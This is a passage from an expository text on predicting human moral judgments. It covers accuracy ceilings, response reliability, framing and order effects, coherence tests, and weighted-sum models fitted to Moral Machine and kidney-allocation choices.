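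accuracy ceiling = mean of max(p, 1 − p)

Suppose half the dilemmas in a test split people 90 to 10 and the other half split them 60 to 40. The ceiling on a model's accuracy is then (0.9 + 0.6) / 2, or 75 per cent. A model could score higher by chance on a short test, but in the long run even one that had every probability exactly right would be wrong a quarter of the time.

The ceiling on a model's accuracy depends as much on the set of questions as on the people who answer them. If three-quarters of the dilemmas had been of the 90–10 kind, the ceiling would have been 82.5 per cent. Researchers can therefore raise a model's accuracy by adding easy questions, and it is hard to compare accuracies from different surveys without knowing how evenly their questions divided people.

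A model can also reach the ceiling without distinguishing between dilemmas. The three dilemmas in the 42-country trolley study drew 81, 72 and, on the footbridge, 51 per cent support. If they come up equally often, the ceiling is 68 per cent. A model that always answers yes also scores 68 per cent, because yes is the majority answer to all three, but its answers don't reflect the lower support for the footbridge.

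Scoring the predicted probabilities instead of the yes-or-no predictions fixes this. One common score is the squared error, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the answer, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. A model that predicts 0.68 for every dilemma has a squared error of 0.218, and one that predicts the three correct probabilities has 0.202. The difference is small, but scoring the yes-or-no predictions would show none.

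### One ceiling for a crowd, another for a person

A 60–40 split on a dilemma can come from very different preferences, as can the average effect of age in the Moral Machine. If 60 people in 100 always say yes and the rest always say no, a model of each individual could be right every time, but if each person says yes 60 per cent of the time, it could be right only 60 per cent of the time. A model with no information about who is answering can't do better than 60 per cent in either case.

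The formula can therefore give two different ceilings on accuracy. If p is the share of all answers that are A, it gives the ceiling for a model that doesn't know who is answering, which is below 100% mainly because people disagree with each other. If p is the probability that one particular person answers A, it gives the ceiling for a model of that person, which is below 100% only because that person's own answers vary. A survey that asks everybody once can estimate only the first ceiling. Estimating the second requires asking each person the same question more than once, and average response stability slightly overestimates it.

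The larger study in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* lets us estimate how accurate a model of the crowd and a model of each individual could be on the same questions. In one pair, patient A would gain 10 years of life and patient B would gain 20, but B was obese and had waited less time. Participants chose A 52.9 per cent of the time, so a model that predicts the same answer for everyone could be only slightly more accurate than chance. Individuals gave their own usual answer 86.4 per cent of the time, so a model of each person could be much more accurate.

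| Pair that divided participants | Ceiling without knowing the person | Approximate ceiling for personal models |
|---|---|---|
| 25 or 20 life-years gained | 63.2% | 85.8% |
| 10 or 20 life-years gained | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| 5 or 10 life-years gained | 71.9% | 87.9% |
| Average | 62.7% | 86.7% |

On these questions, most of what looks like unpredictability is disagreement between people who are each fairly predictable. The results in *Moral Change or Noise?* are consistent with this. Keswani and colleagues trained a language model, GPT-2, on half of everybody's answers pooled together, without identifying who gave each answer. GPT-2 made more errors than the personal neural networks in all four groups of participants.

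Asking people the same question twice can show that there is a ceiling on how accurately a model can predict each person's answers, but it can't show how high the ceiling is. Leaving aside those who used the midpoint itself, 14 per cent of participants crossed it between one week and the next. If all participants were equally changeable, each would have to give their usual answer about 92 per cent of the time to produce that figure, and the ceiling would be about 92 per cent. But 14 per cent would also switch if 28 per cent of participants chose a side at random, with equal probability, and everyone else always gave the same answer. The ceiling would then be 86 per cent. Asking each person more times would help show which explanation is closer to the truth.

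Even an accuracy ceiling calculated for one person depends on the model's inputs. If someone chooses patient A in the first five sessions and patient B in the last five, their response stability is 0.5, the lowest possible value. A model given only the patients' features will be wrong half the time, but one also given the date could be right every time. Some of the variation in the kidney studies may come from the order of the features, which the researchers deliberately shuffled. The remaining variation is "noise" only in the sense that nobody has found an input that predicts it.

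### The limit on correlations

Ratings need a different limit from choices between patients, because a predicted rating can be close without being exact, such as a 5 when the person answers 6. Researchers usually report the correlation between predicted and actual ratings, which is 1 when the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

Think of each rating as the sum of a stable part, which the person would bring to the question every time, and a random part that is new on each occasion. Reliability is the share of the variance in the ratings that comes from the stable part. If the random parts are independent and equally large on both occasions, it equals the correlation between the two sets of ratings. A model can track the stable part but not the random part, so even a perfect model has a correlation with the ratings of only

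highest possible correlation = √reliability

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found that people's ratings in the first and second week correlated at 0.55 to 0.74 for individual dilemmas, and at 0.66 overall. A model's predictions could therefore correlate with people's ratings at up to 0.81, the square root of 0.66. Such a model would predict the ratings better than people's own ratings from the week before, because those contain a random part that a good model would leave out.

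Reliability also depends on how much people differ from each other. Fewer participants switched sides on the Transplant dilemma than on the footbridge dilemma (8 per cent against 10), but its correlation was lower (0.61 against 0.72). This can happen when nearly everybody gives a similar answer, because the stable differences between people are then small and even a little random variation is large by comparison.

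Averaging ratings over people raises the limit on a model's accuracy. Suppose differences between vignettes account for 30 per cent of the variance in individual ratings, and the other 70 per cent comes from differences between people and random variation (again, the numbers are made up). A model that doesn't know who is answering can reach a correlation of at most √0.3, or 0.55, with individual ratings. If the researcher averages the ratings of 50 people for each vignette, the 70 falls to 70/50, or 1.4. Reliability becomes 30/31.4, and the limit, which is its square root, rises to 0.98. A correlation of 0.9 with average ratings may be an achievement, but it doesn't mean the model could predict one person's ratings nearly as well.

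### How much of the possible gain does a model achieve?

Once the ceiling is known, there is a natural way to judge a model against it. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, compare a model's improvement over a naive baseline with the greatest improvement that anyone could make using the same features:

completeness = (baseline error − model error) / (baseline error − lowest possible error)

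A lookup table can be used to estimate the lowest possible error. It lists every distinct question and predicts the most common answer to each in the training data. In one application, people chose among three moves in games that were new to them. Random guessing was wrong 66 per cent of the time, a well-known psychological model 49 per cent, and the lookup table 41 per cent. The model's completeness, meaning its share of the possible improvement over guessing, was (0.66 − 0.49) / (0.66 − 0.41), or 68 per cent. On another set of games, the model was wrong 44 per cent of the time and the lookup table 34 per cent, and completeness was about the same at 67 per cent. The model made fewer errors on the second set because people's moves in those games were easier to predict.

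Completeness can be high even when accuracy is poor. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) lists several problems, such as choices between lotteries, where economic models fall well short of perfect prediction but capture nearly everything predictable from the features.

For moral judgment, a model's completeness depends heavily on which ceiling goes into the formula. Suppose a model is right 60 per cent of the time on the three disputed kidney pairs, where a coin would be right 50 per cent of the time. Its completeness would be 10 / 12.7, or 79 per cent, against the crowd's ceiling of 62.7 per cent, which leaves little room for improvement. Against the personal ceiling of 86.7 per cent, it would be only 10 / 36.7, or 27 per cent. To improve much further, the model would need to know something about the person answering.

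A model may need only a little information about a person to predict their answers more accurately. Fudenberg and colleagues studied how people value lotteries, and sorted participants into three groups according to their answers to five of the lotteries. Knowing only a person's group reduced the lowest achievable squared error from 65.6 to 55.5. The result may not hold for moral judgments, but the method would also apply to them.

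A model can also score high on completeness because it is flexible enough to fit almost anything. *Theory as data compression* (2026) describes a companion measure, restrictiveness, which depends on how well the model can fit artificial data. A good fit to human data counts for less if the model could also have fitted many patterns that people never show.

Lookup tables are practical for the trolley problem, where tens of thousands of people have answered the same three questions, but not for most kidney surveys. The larger study in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* had 5,760,000 possible pairs, so hardly any random pair would come up twice. Researchers can instead estimate the accuracy ceiling for a few pairs by repeating them, as the kidney studies did, or train a flexible algorithm on all the answers and use its accuracy as the estimate. But the algorithm may miss patterns, so its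 accuracy shows only that the ceiling is at least that high.

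## Do wording and order change moral judgments, and are the answers coherent as a set?

Asking a person the same question more often averages out random variation in their answers. Other changes, such as those caused by wording, go mostly in one direction and don't average out. Suppose someone would approve of switching the trolley 70 times in 100 when the question mentions saving the five workers, but 50 times in 100 when it mentions killing the one. A researcher who asks ten times with the first wording will typically be about 14 percentage points off the true figure of 70, and one who asks 1,000 times will be about 1.4 points off. But neither can tell from those answers that the second wording would have produced 50. Testing a model on held-out answers to the first wording won't reveal this either, so the model can predict those answers well and still be 20 points off when the question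 is reworded.

Psychologists call it a framing effect when new wording changes people's judgment of a case but leaves the facts of the case unchanged. Many also use the term for order effects, in which a judgment depends on which cases the person saw first.

### "Saved" and "die"

*Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions* (Petrinovich and O'Neill, 1996) reports an early experiment in which half of the participants read dilemmas with a "Kill" wording and the other half read the same dilemmas with a "Save" wording. More people agreed to act when the question was about saving, even though the outcomes were identical.

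Most later studies use the disease problem, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. A disease is expected to kill 600 people. One programme will certainly save 200 of them, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, report that 72 per cent of the original participants favoured the certain programme when told that it would save 200 people, but only 22 per cent did when told that 400 people would die.

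A difference this large affects the accuracy ceiling. If half of the participants see each wording, 47 per cent of all answers favour the certain programme, so a model that does not use the wording can be right at most 53 per cent of the time. A model that uses the wording can predict the certain programme for "saved" and the gamble for "die", and will be right 75 per cent of the time. The wording improves prediction even though hardly anyone would give it as a moral reason.

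Expertise in philosophy doesn't seem to protect people from the effects of wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. On the first such problem they saw, 79 per cent of the philosophers chose the gamble when the options were described by how many people would die, and 32 per cent when they were described by how many would be saved. The figures for the others were 83 and 43 per cent.

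One objection is that the two descriptions don't mean quite the same thing. "200 people will be saved" could mean that at least 200 will be, and "400 people will die" could mean that at least 400 will. It would then be reasonable to prefer the certain programme under the first description but not the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that, if so, the wording should have had the same effect on the second problem that participants saw as on the first. Instead, answers to the second problem moved towards those that people gave under the opposite wording.

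The objection is stronger for other changes of wording. *Wording effects in moral judgments* compares four adjectives across 15 vignettes, and reports that people were more willing to judge an act "wrong" or "inappropriate" than "forbidden" or "blameworthy". This may not be a framing effect, since someone can consistently think that an act was wrong but that the person who did it was not to blame. Even so, a model fitted to ratings of wrongness may not predict ratings of blame.

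### Which case comes first

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found order effects of similar size in philosophers and two comparison groups. In a 2015 study, they repeated the test with runaway boxcars. Each participant rated the switch case and one other, either pushing a man into the boxcar's path or pulling a lever to drop him there through a trapdoor. Ratings ran from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

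| Case | Average rating when seen first | Average rating when seen second | Difference in standard deviations (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |

The rating of each case shifted towards that of the case before it, but the switch's rating shifted much more than the push's. People who have just condemned the push seem to carry some of that disapproval over to the switch, whereas approving of the switch does little to make the push acceptable. As a result, 45 per cent of participants rated the two cases the same when the push came first, but only 24 per cent did when the switch came first. Researchers who always present the switch first will therefore find a sharper distinction between the cases than those who always present the push first.

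Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried to eliminate these effects by telling half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and by making them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long over the boxcar cases, but the order and framing effects were no smaller. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems or who said they already had a stable opinion. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26 per cent rated the two boxcar cases equally when the switch case came first, compared with 56 per cent when it came second. This shift was larger than the one among other philosophers, but there were only 99 of these specialists and the difference between the groups may be due to chance.

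The evidence that order also changes people's general principles is weaker. One such principle, the doctrine of double effect, holds that it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect. In the 2012 study, 62 per cent of philosophers who saw the side-effect cases first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46 per cent of those who saw the means cases first. In 2015 the figures were 59 and 62 per cent, so the effect did not reappear.

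### The view from the car and from the crossing

In *The Moral Machine experiment*, visitors viewed the crossing from outside. In *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019) asked people to imagine being the passenger, the pedestrian or an observer, and then to choose what the car should be programmed to do. In their first study, with 609 participants after exclusions, the car had to kill either one passenger or one pedestrian. Participants chose to kill the pedestrian in 32 per cent of choices made as the passenger, 31 per cent as an observer and 23 per cent as the pedestrian.

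Most people spared the pedestrian even when they imagined sitting in the car, but the point of view still shifted their answers. The odds of sacrificing the pedestrian were 1.64 times as high when participants imagined being the passenger as when they imagined being the pedestrian. This ratio was between 1.55 and 1.86 in each of the first six studies, although in two of them the difference could have been due to chance. The question was how to program the car, so the answer should not have depended on which person a participant imagined being.

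Time pressure had a larger effect in the first study. Participants with five seconds to answer sacrificed the pedestrian 22 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for those with 30 seconds. That comparison is less reliable, because Frank and colleagues removed a quarter of their participants for answering too slowly in the five-second group or too quickly in the 30-second group. The two groups may therefore have contained different kinds of people.

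### How large are framing effects?

McDonald and colleagues pooled 146 experiments on positive and negative wordings, with 49,564 participants. The average effect was 0.50 standard deviations in experiments that showed each wording to a different group. If judgments follow a bell curve and people split 50–50 under one wording, an effect of this size gives about a 69–31 split under the other.

The true average is probably smaller, because journals are more likely to publish striking results. Small studies with weak effects were largely missing from the data, and suspiciously many results were only just statistically significant. McDonald and colleagues estimated what the missing studies would have shown, which reduced the average to 0.22, or a split of about 59–41. This correction assumes that the results would be symmetrical if no studies were missing, so 0.22 is also uncertain.

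The disease problem and close variants of it supplied about 85 per cent of the effect sizes. The original and the variants each averaged about 0.54, but the variants and the few unrelated scenarios together averaged 0.46, so the unrelated ones must have had weaker effects. A kidney survey or a questionnaire about lying may be less sensitive to wording than the headline figure implies.

### Do framing effects make moral judgments unreliable?

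The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who also worked on the meta-analysis, argues that framing effects threaten moral intuitionism, the view that some moral judgments are justified without supporting argument. Wording doesn't change whether an act is right, so if people would call the same act right under one wording and wrong under another, at least one of those judgments is mistaken. A process that often produces such mistakes is unreliable. He concludes that, since framing effects occur in many circumstances and we ought to know this, we should not trust our intuitions in those circumstances without independent confirmation.

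Demaree-Cotton (2016), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, accepts that unreliable intuitions need such confirmation, but asks how often framing determines a judgment. In one of her examples, Nick lies about a defect in the car he is selling to Kathy. When participants read the version with strangers first, 88 per cent rated the lie as worse if Nick and Kathy were friends, compared with 66 per cent when they read the version with friends first. Demaree-Cotton takes the 22-point difference as the chance that order determined a person's judgment, which leaves a 78 per cent chance that the judgment would have been the same in either order. Across the significant effects she collected, the average chance of the judgment staying the same was 80 per cent. She thinks this is probably good enough for a judgment to be justified until someone finds a reason to doubt it.

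But a difference between two groups gives only the minimum share of people whose answers would change. In Nick's case, 88 per cent of people rated the lie to a friend as worse in the first order and 66 per cent did in the second, so at least 22 per cent would have changed their answer. The share could be as high as 46 per cent, if the 12 per cent who did not rate that lie as worse in the first order would all have done so in the second, and 34 per cent would have moved the opposite way. Demaree-Cotton's 80 per cent is therefore the highest possible average share of judgments that would stay the same, and it is right only if nobody moves against the general trend. Some people surely do, if only because answers also vary at random when the wording stays the same.

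Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, point out that experiments with separate groups cannot establish how many people change their judgments. They showed the same participants both versions for four types of framing, and concluded that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments. This design is better for measuring how many people change, although participants who notice the two versions may try to answer them alike.

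Framing experiments can show that a judgment is unreliable, but a judgment that stays the same under both frames may still be wrong. Suppose that a yes-or-no question has one right answer and that 20 per cent of people would change their answer with the frame. Each of them is wrong under one of the two frames, which adds 10 percentage points to the error rate averaged across frames. The other 80 per cent could all be right or all be wrong, so the total error rate could be anything from 10 to 90 per cent.

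Demaree-Cotton's better argument is that her table mostly covers dilemmas, on which people often have no firm view. Research outside ethics finds weaker framing effects on strongly held attitudes, and it seems unlikely that a change of wording would make many people approve of torturing a child. But real situations may contain several frames at once. If three frames acted independently and each had a 20 per cent chance of changing a judgment, the judgment would stay the same under all three only 51 per cent of the time. When Demaree-Cotton considered this objection, nobody had tested how frames combine.

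*Reliable but not home free? (2016)* adds that framing can change how strongly a person holds a verdict even when the verdict stays the same, which matters for anyone who models ratings. The average rating of the switch case moved by a full point between the two orders, though it stayed near the middle of the scale in both.

### Could one ranking have produced all the answers?

Framing experiments compare answers to what is supposed to be the same question, but answers to different questions can also conflict. Suppose someone would give a kidney to patient A rather than B, to B rather than C, and to C rather than A. Each choice is reasonable on its own, but no ranking of the three patients could produce all of them, because whichever patient is ranked first loses one comparison.

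Economists call this kind of check a revealed-preference test. It shows whether some ranking, however odd, fits every choice, without assuming a weighted sum or any other formula. With three options compared in pairs, the test is easy to pass, because only two of the eight possible sets of answers are circular. Someone tossing a coin would pass three times out of four, so a useful test needs many overlapping choices.

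In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) gave 1,745 American participants 21 scenarios about a war. Country A is certain to defeat country B, and can shorten the fighting by bombing B's civilians. The more civilians it kills, the fewer soldiers die on both sides. The scenarios differed in how many people were at risk and how many soldiers were saved per civilian killed. Most allowed a compromise, killing some civilians to save some of the soldiers.

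Two of the scenarios show how the answers can conflict. In one, the options include killing 3 million civilians and losing no soldiers, and killing 1 million civilians and letting 4 million soldiers die. Suppose a participant chooses the first option. In the other scenario, the same participant chooses to kill 1 million civilians and let 4 million soldiers die rather than kill 2 million civilians and lose no soldiers. Together, these choices imply that killing 3 million civilians is better than killing 2 million when no soldiers die either way, although killing 2 million is clearly better.

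A participant could commit up to 152 violations of this kind. In the baseline version, where neither the soldiers nor the civilians had wanted the war, 71 per cent of participants committed none and 94 per cent committed seven or fewer. Simulated participants who answered at random had a median of 61. A stricter comparison used simulated participants whose answer to each scenario came from a randomly chosen real person. Their average response to the numbers matched that of real people, but their median was 45 violations, so the real participants must have been following something more stable than the average tendency.

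Anyone who always spares every civilian, or always minimises deaths, automatically commits no violations, and 367 people gave the same extreme answer throughout. But 71 per cent of participants chose a compromise at least once, and of those who did so in the baseline version, 59 per cent still had no violations. Guzmán and colleagues conclude that people have an intuitive system that weighs conflicting values and picks the option that feels most right. They present this as a challenge to the psychologist Joshua Greene's theory that moral dilemmas set an emotional prohibition on harm against conscious calculation of benefits. Greene answered that his theory "does not deny that people can make compromise judgments". In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) respond that the theory still cannot explain compromises that are coherent with each other.

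The test is better evidence about people's answers than about how they reach them. If every intermediate option were available, a person who always spared half the civilians and saved half the soldiers would pass perfectly, because that option has the highest product of civilians spared and soldiers saved. Yet this crude rule ignores how many soldiers each civilian's death would save. Participants as a group did not follow it, since the share of soldiers they saved rose when each civilian's death saved more of them, but some individuals may have used it or something similar.

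### Coherent today, different next week

These results are compatible with the sacrificial dilemmas in which over half of participants crossed the midpoint at least once within a week, because a person can apply one set of weights throughout a session and a different set in the next. Suppose a participant counts one civilian as equal to 2.5 soldiers on Monday and to 1.5 on Thursday. On Monday they refuse to kill 1 million civilians to save 2 million soldiers. On Thursday they agree to kill 1 million civilians to save only 1.75 million soldiers. Each day's answers fit a single ranking, but no ranking on which saving more soldiers is better fits both days.

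Guzmán and colleagues think that the mind constructs the weights for each situation and then lets them fade. They also showed each participant a second version of the war, in which either the civilians had supported it or the soldiers had volunteered. In a formula fitted to the average answers, the baseline weights were 0.61 on civilians and 0.39 on soldiers. The weight on civilians fell to 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war and rose to 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered. Most of the 78 per cent of participants whose answers differed between versions had no violations within either version. New weights can evidently form within minutes. But people had a good reason to change them here, and the session took only about 15 minutes, so the study could not show whether the weights also drift from day to day without a reason.

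Order effects may also contribute to the coherence. Participants who condemned the push and then rated the switch as equally bad were consistent with their first answer, and would have been consistent with a milder one if the switch had come first. If people tend to stay close to their first answer, a long session will produce coherent answers around a starting point that is partly accidental. Asking more questions in that session will make the estimate of a person's views more precise, but won't show how much those views depend on the starting point. Researchers can find that out only by testing again on another day, in another order or with different wording.

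## How well do weighted features predict moral choices?

Inconsistent answers limit any model's accuracy, but a model can also predict poorly because its formula is wrong. Researchers usually start with a weighted sum of features, which predicts moral choices well, even for people who describe their own reasoning quite differently.

### Finding the weights

Suppose a person compares ten pairs of kidney patients in which patient A has one more dependent and the two are otherwise alike, and chooses A seven times. If the weight per dependent were 0.5, the logistic rule would give a probability of 0.62 for choosing A each time, and a probability of 0.62⁷ × 0.38³, or about 0.0019, for this exact series of answers. With a weight of 2, the series would have a probability of about 0.0007. The series is most probable, at 0.0022, when the weight is 0.85, which makes the probability of choosing A exactly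 0.7.

Real surveys vary many features at once, so a computer adjusts all the weights together until no further change makes the participants' answers more probable. On the answers used for fitting, the model's average prediction for each feature then matches the participants' choices. If participants in a car survey saved illegally crossing pedestrians 40 per cent of the time, the model's probabilities of saving them also average 40 per cent. Those probabilities may still be badly wrong for a particular kind of dilemma. The model can greatly underestimate how often participants save these pedestrians when the car could hit a cat instead, as long as it overestimates it in enough other dilemmas to keep the average at 40 per cent.

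### What adding up assumes

An additive model can cover millions of dilemmas with a few weights because it assumes that each feature's contribution doesn't depend on the other features. Suppose patients A and B are identical, so the probability of choosing A is 0.5. Giving A ten more years of life raises it to 0.73, and giving A a dependent instead raises it to 0.62. The log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), rise from 0 to about 1.0 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so an additive model must predict log-odds of 1.5 when A has both, or a probability of 0.82. A person who ignores life-years once a patient has a dependent would stay at 0.62, and no set of weights could fit all three of that person's answers.

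Cousins and colleagues identify assumptions about a person's choices between two patients that lead to an additive model. Swapping the patients' positions must make no difference. The probabilities of choosing A over B and B over C must determine the probability of choosing A over C. The effect of changing two features must follow from the effects of changing each one alone. Together with a continuity condition, these assumptions imply that each feature has its own curve, that a patient's value is the sum of the curves, and that an S-shaped function turns the difference between two patients' values into the probability of choosing one over the other.

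Additivity is therefore a weaker assumption than linearity. If every curve is a straight line and the S-shaped function is the logistic one, the model is the ordinary weighted sum. But the model would still be additive if a curve jumped at the first dependent and stayed flat afterwards.

### Fifteen million car dilemmas

In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019), Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths tested weighted sums on a much larger scale than any kidney survey allows. They used 15,226,477 decisions from the Moral Machine website, all about dilemmas in which an empty car must kill one of two groups of pedestrians. Twenty kinds of character appear in these groups, including girls, doctors, criminals and dogs.

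One model gives each kind of character a value and adds up the values on each side:

value of a side = Σ (value of each kind of character × number of them on that side)

Another model leaves out who the characters are and uses two principles. It subtracts a penalty from a side's score if the car has to swerve to save that side, and another if the pedestrians on that side are crossing illegally. A third model combines the character values with these penalties, for 22 weights in all. In all three models, the logistic rule turns the difference between the two sides' scores into a probability.

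Agrawal and colleagues call the first model "Utilitarian", although it can assign a doctor a higher value than a homeless man, which conflicts with Bentham's principle that everybody's well-being counts equally. They call the second model "Deontological" and the third "Hybrid".

The researchers used a neural network as a benchmark. A neural network is a program that passes its inputs through layers of simple calculations and can represent almost any pattern, given enough data. This one received the same information as the combined model, but its more than 3,000 adjustable numbers allowed any character to count differently depending on who else was present. The researchers fitted every model to about 80 per cent of the dilemmas and tested it on the rest, so the test included only dilemmas that had not been used in the fitting.

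The combined model predicted 75.6 per cent of these choices correctly and the network 76.8 per cent. With small samples the combined model did better, because a network needs many examples to benefit from its flexibility. In an earlier paper, *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019), which used about 12.5 million of the website's decisions, the networks overtook the weighted sums only at around 100,000 decisions. An ordinary laboratory experiment would have collected too few decisions to show that the weighted sums were missing anything.

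### Why compare the model with the network?

The dilemmas where a model's predictions differ most from people's answers can show what the model is missing. For the combined model, the largest difference was in a dilemma where the car was heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, with a dog and three cats on the other side. Of the 649 visitors who saw it, 99.4 per cent chose to kill the humans, while the model had predicted 11.5 per cent.

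Agrawal and colleagues then looked up 44 similar dilemmas, which set the same kinds of people against dogs and cats, with equal numbers on both sides and no crossing signal. In each, between 11.3 and 25.5 per cent of visitors chose to kill the humans. The network's prediction for the odd dilemma, 16.8 per cent, was within that range. The combined model had therefore been about right, and changing it to fit the 99.4 per cent would have made it worse.

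The general argument needs only a little algebra. For each dilemma, let f be the true share of people who would choose one side, g the simple model's prediction and y the share recorded in the data, which differs from f by a random error with variance σ². Averaged over dilemmas,

average of (y − g)² = average of (f − g)² + σ²

The researcher wants to know f − g, but the data also contain the random error. If n is the network's prediction, comparing the simple model with the network gives

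average of (n − g)² = average of (f − g)² + average of (n − f)² + 2 × average of (f − g)(n − f)

The network is the better guide whenever the last two terms sum to less than σ². Suppose the true share is 0.30 and the simple model predicts 0.40, so the squared error is 0.01. With 25 answers to the dilemma, random error adds 0.0084 on average, nearly doubling the apparent squared error. If the network is typically off by 0.03 and its errors are unrelated to the simple model's, it adds only 0.0009. The network's advantage is greatest at the top of the list, because the largest discrepancies among many thousands of dilemmas tend to have the largest random errors.

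Nobody knows f, so researchers can't check this condition directly. Agrawal and colleagues treated it as met once the network predicted new dilemmas better than the simple model did.

Random error of this kind can't explain the 99.4 per cent. If 17 per cent of people would kill the humans, the share among 649 visitors would rarely differ from that by more than three percentage points. There must be another cause, perhaps a fault in the records or one visitor submitting the same answer hundreds of times. The algebra doesn't cover such errors, but the network is still useful because its prediction draws on many similar dilemmas.

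### What the weighted sum was missing

The combined model and the network differed most on dilemmas that pitted a human crossing illegally against an animal crossing legally. In the earlier paper's data, for example, 77.9 per cent of visitors swerved to save a pregnant woman who was crossing illegally, killing a cat that was crossing legally. The network predicted 79.7 per cent and the weighted sum predicted 41.1 per cent.

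The weighted sum went wrong because the penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally added up to more than the difference in value between the woman and the cat. Raising the value of every human would correct this but would probably make other predictions worse. Each extra person adds the same value, so the model would then exaggerate the preference for saving larger groups.

Agrawal and colleagues added a term that applies only when one side is human and the other is animal. The next group of errors involved age, so they added a term for dilemmas between old and young people. Both contrasts were among six that the Moral Machine's designers had built into the dilemmas, so the researchers added the other four. Accuracy rose from 0.756 to 0.760. In three more rounds, they added contrasts that the designers had not built in, such as doctors against other people, and then combinations of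 these contrasts with the signal and the car's course. The weighted sum was then as accurate as the network.

A standard statistical search was less successful. It started with 1,562 features, including combinations of two or three of the original inputs, and repeatedly discarded those with no clear effect. The final model had 181 features and an accuracy of 0.758. The search could not find the "humans against animals" feature because it depends on at least 20 of the original inputs at once.

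The final model is still a weighted sum, but it has more than 200 terms, many of which exist because the original features did not simply add up. This also makes the individual weights hard to interpret. For example, most of the difference in how visitors valued a man and a dog comes from a separate term for humans against animals, which has a weight of 1.034. The weights for the man and the dog themselves are almost equal, at 0.339 and 0.333.

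### How close is the final model to the ceiling?

The table gives each model's accuracy on new dilemmas. The last column is completeness, which is how much of the possible improvement over guessing the model achieves. For the final model, completeness is (0.768 − 0.5) / (0.804 − 0.5), or 0.88.

| Model | Accuracy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Principles only | 0.630 | 0.43 |
| Values only | 0.719 | 0.72 |
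| Values and principles | 0.756 | 0.84 |
| Final weighted sum | 0.768 | 0.88 |
| Neural network | 0.768 | 0.88 |
| Empirical upper bound | 0.804 | 1 |

Most of the predictive power comes from the first 22 weights. The nearly 200 remaining terms raise completeness by only 0.04, because the dilemmas they correct are a small part of the total. Overall accuracy can therefore hide large mistakes. The combined model was off by 37 percentage points in the case of the pregnant woman and the cat, yet it was only 1.2 points less accurate than the network over all dilemmas.

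The upper bound of 0.804 is too high. Agrawal and colleagues calculated it with a lookup table and, as they point out, tested the table on the same answers they had used to fill it. If only one visitor has seen a dilemma, the table is automatically right about that visitor. If three visitors answer a dilemma on which people are evenly divided, they all agree a quarter of the time and otherwise split two to one. The table is right 75 per cent of the time on average, although nobody could predict a fourth visitor's answer better than a coin toss would. The table also scores almost perfectly on the dilemma with the 99.4 per cent, where the recorded answers are probably an error.

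The real ceiling for a model without information about who is answering can't be much below 0.768, since two models reached that figure on new dilemmas. The final model's completeness is therefore between 0.88 and 1.

### Testing the new patterns on new people

Some patterns found by searching a huge dataset will be accidental. Agrawal and colleagues therefore tested three of theirs in experiments with 2,086 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. They registered their predictions beforehand.

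The final model needed a special term for dilemmas between criminals and animals, because visitors did not favour criminals over animals as they did other humans. In the experiment, participants chose between a dog and one of four people: a criminal, a homeless man, an old man or an ordinary man. They saved the criminal 63 to 78 per cent of the time, depending on the signal and the car's course, and the other men 79 to 91 per cent. All 18 comparisons were statistically significant.

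However, the rates at which participants saved characters were very different from those on the Moral Machine website. When the car was heading for a criminal who was crossing illegally, 37 per cent of the website's visitors saved him, compared with 63 per cent of the new participants. A model fitted to the website's data would have correctly predicted that participants would save criminals less often than other people, but wrongly predicted that most would not save this criminal.

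Another experiment tested additivity. If values add up, adding an ordinary man to each side should not change how people choose between a boy and an old man, because the added values cancel out. On the website, it made little difference unless the boy's side was crossing illegally. When the car was heading for that side, 64 per cent of visitors saved the boy on his own, but only 52 per cent saved him when an ordinary man was with him. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse a child for crossing illegally but blame an adult who does so.

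In the experiment, three of the four predicted differences were statistically significant, and seven of the eight comparisons expected to show no difference showed none. But in the published table of percentages for the same dilemma, participants saved the boy's side 71 per cent of the time with the man and 64 per cent without him, the opposite of what happened on the website. Unless two of the table's column headings are swapped, the experiment confirmed that the extra adult matters but did not support the explanation.

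In the last experiment, the crossings had no signal. When the car was heading for a woman and the alternative was a man, 55 per cent of participants saved her, close to 50 per cent, the average of the rates for legal and illegal crossings. When it was heading for the man, only 14 per cent saved him, well below the corresponding average of 25 per cent. The same pattern appeared with athletes and large people, and all eight predictions were correct. Agrawal and colleagues suspect motivated reasoning, in which participants want to save the woman and so assume that the man in the car's path is at fault. The experiment did not test that explanation, but it showed that the effect of a missing signal depends on who is crossing, which a single weight can't represent.

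### What people say they do with the features

A model fitted to millions of visitors is weak evidence of how any one of them thinks. Keswani and colleagues studied individual thinking more directly by interviewing 20 people and asking them to explain their choices as they made them. Participants imagined serving on a hospital committee designing rules for kidney allocation. They first said which facts about a patient should count, then chose between the patients in each of three pairs.

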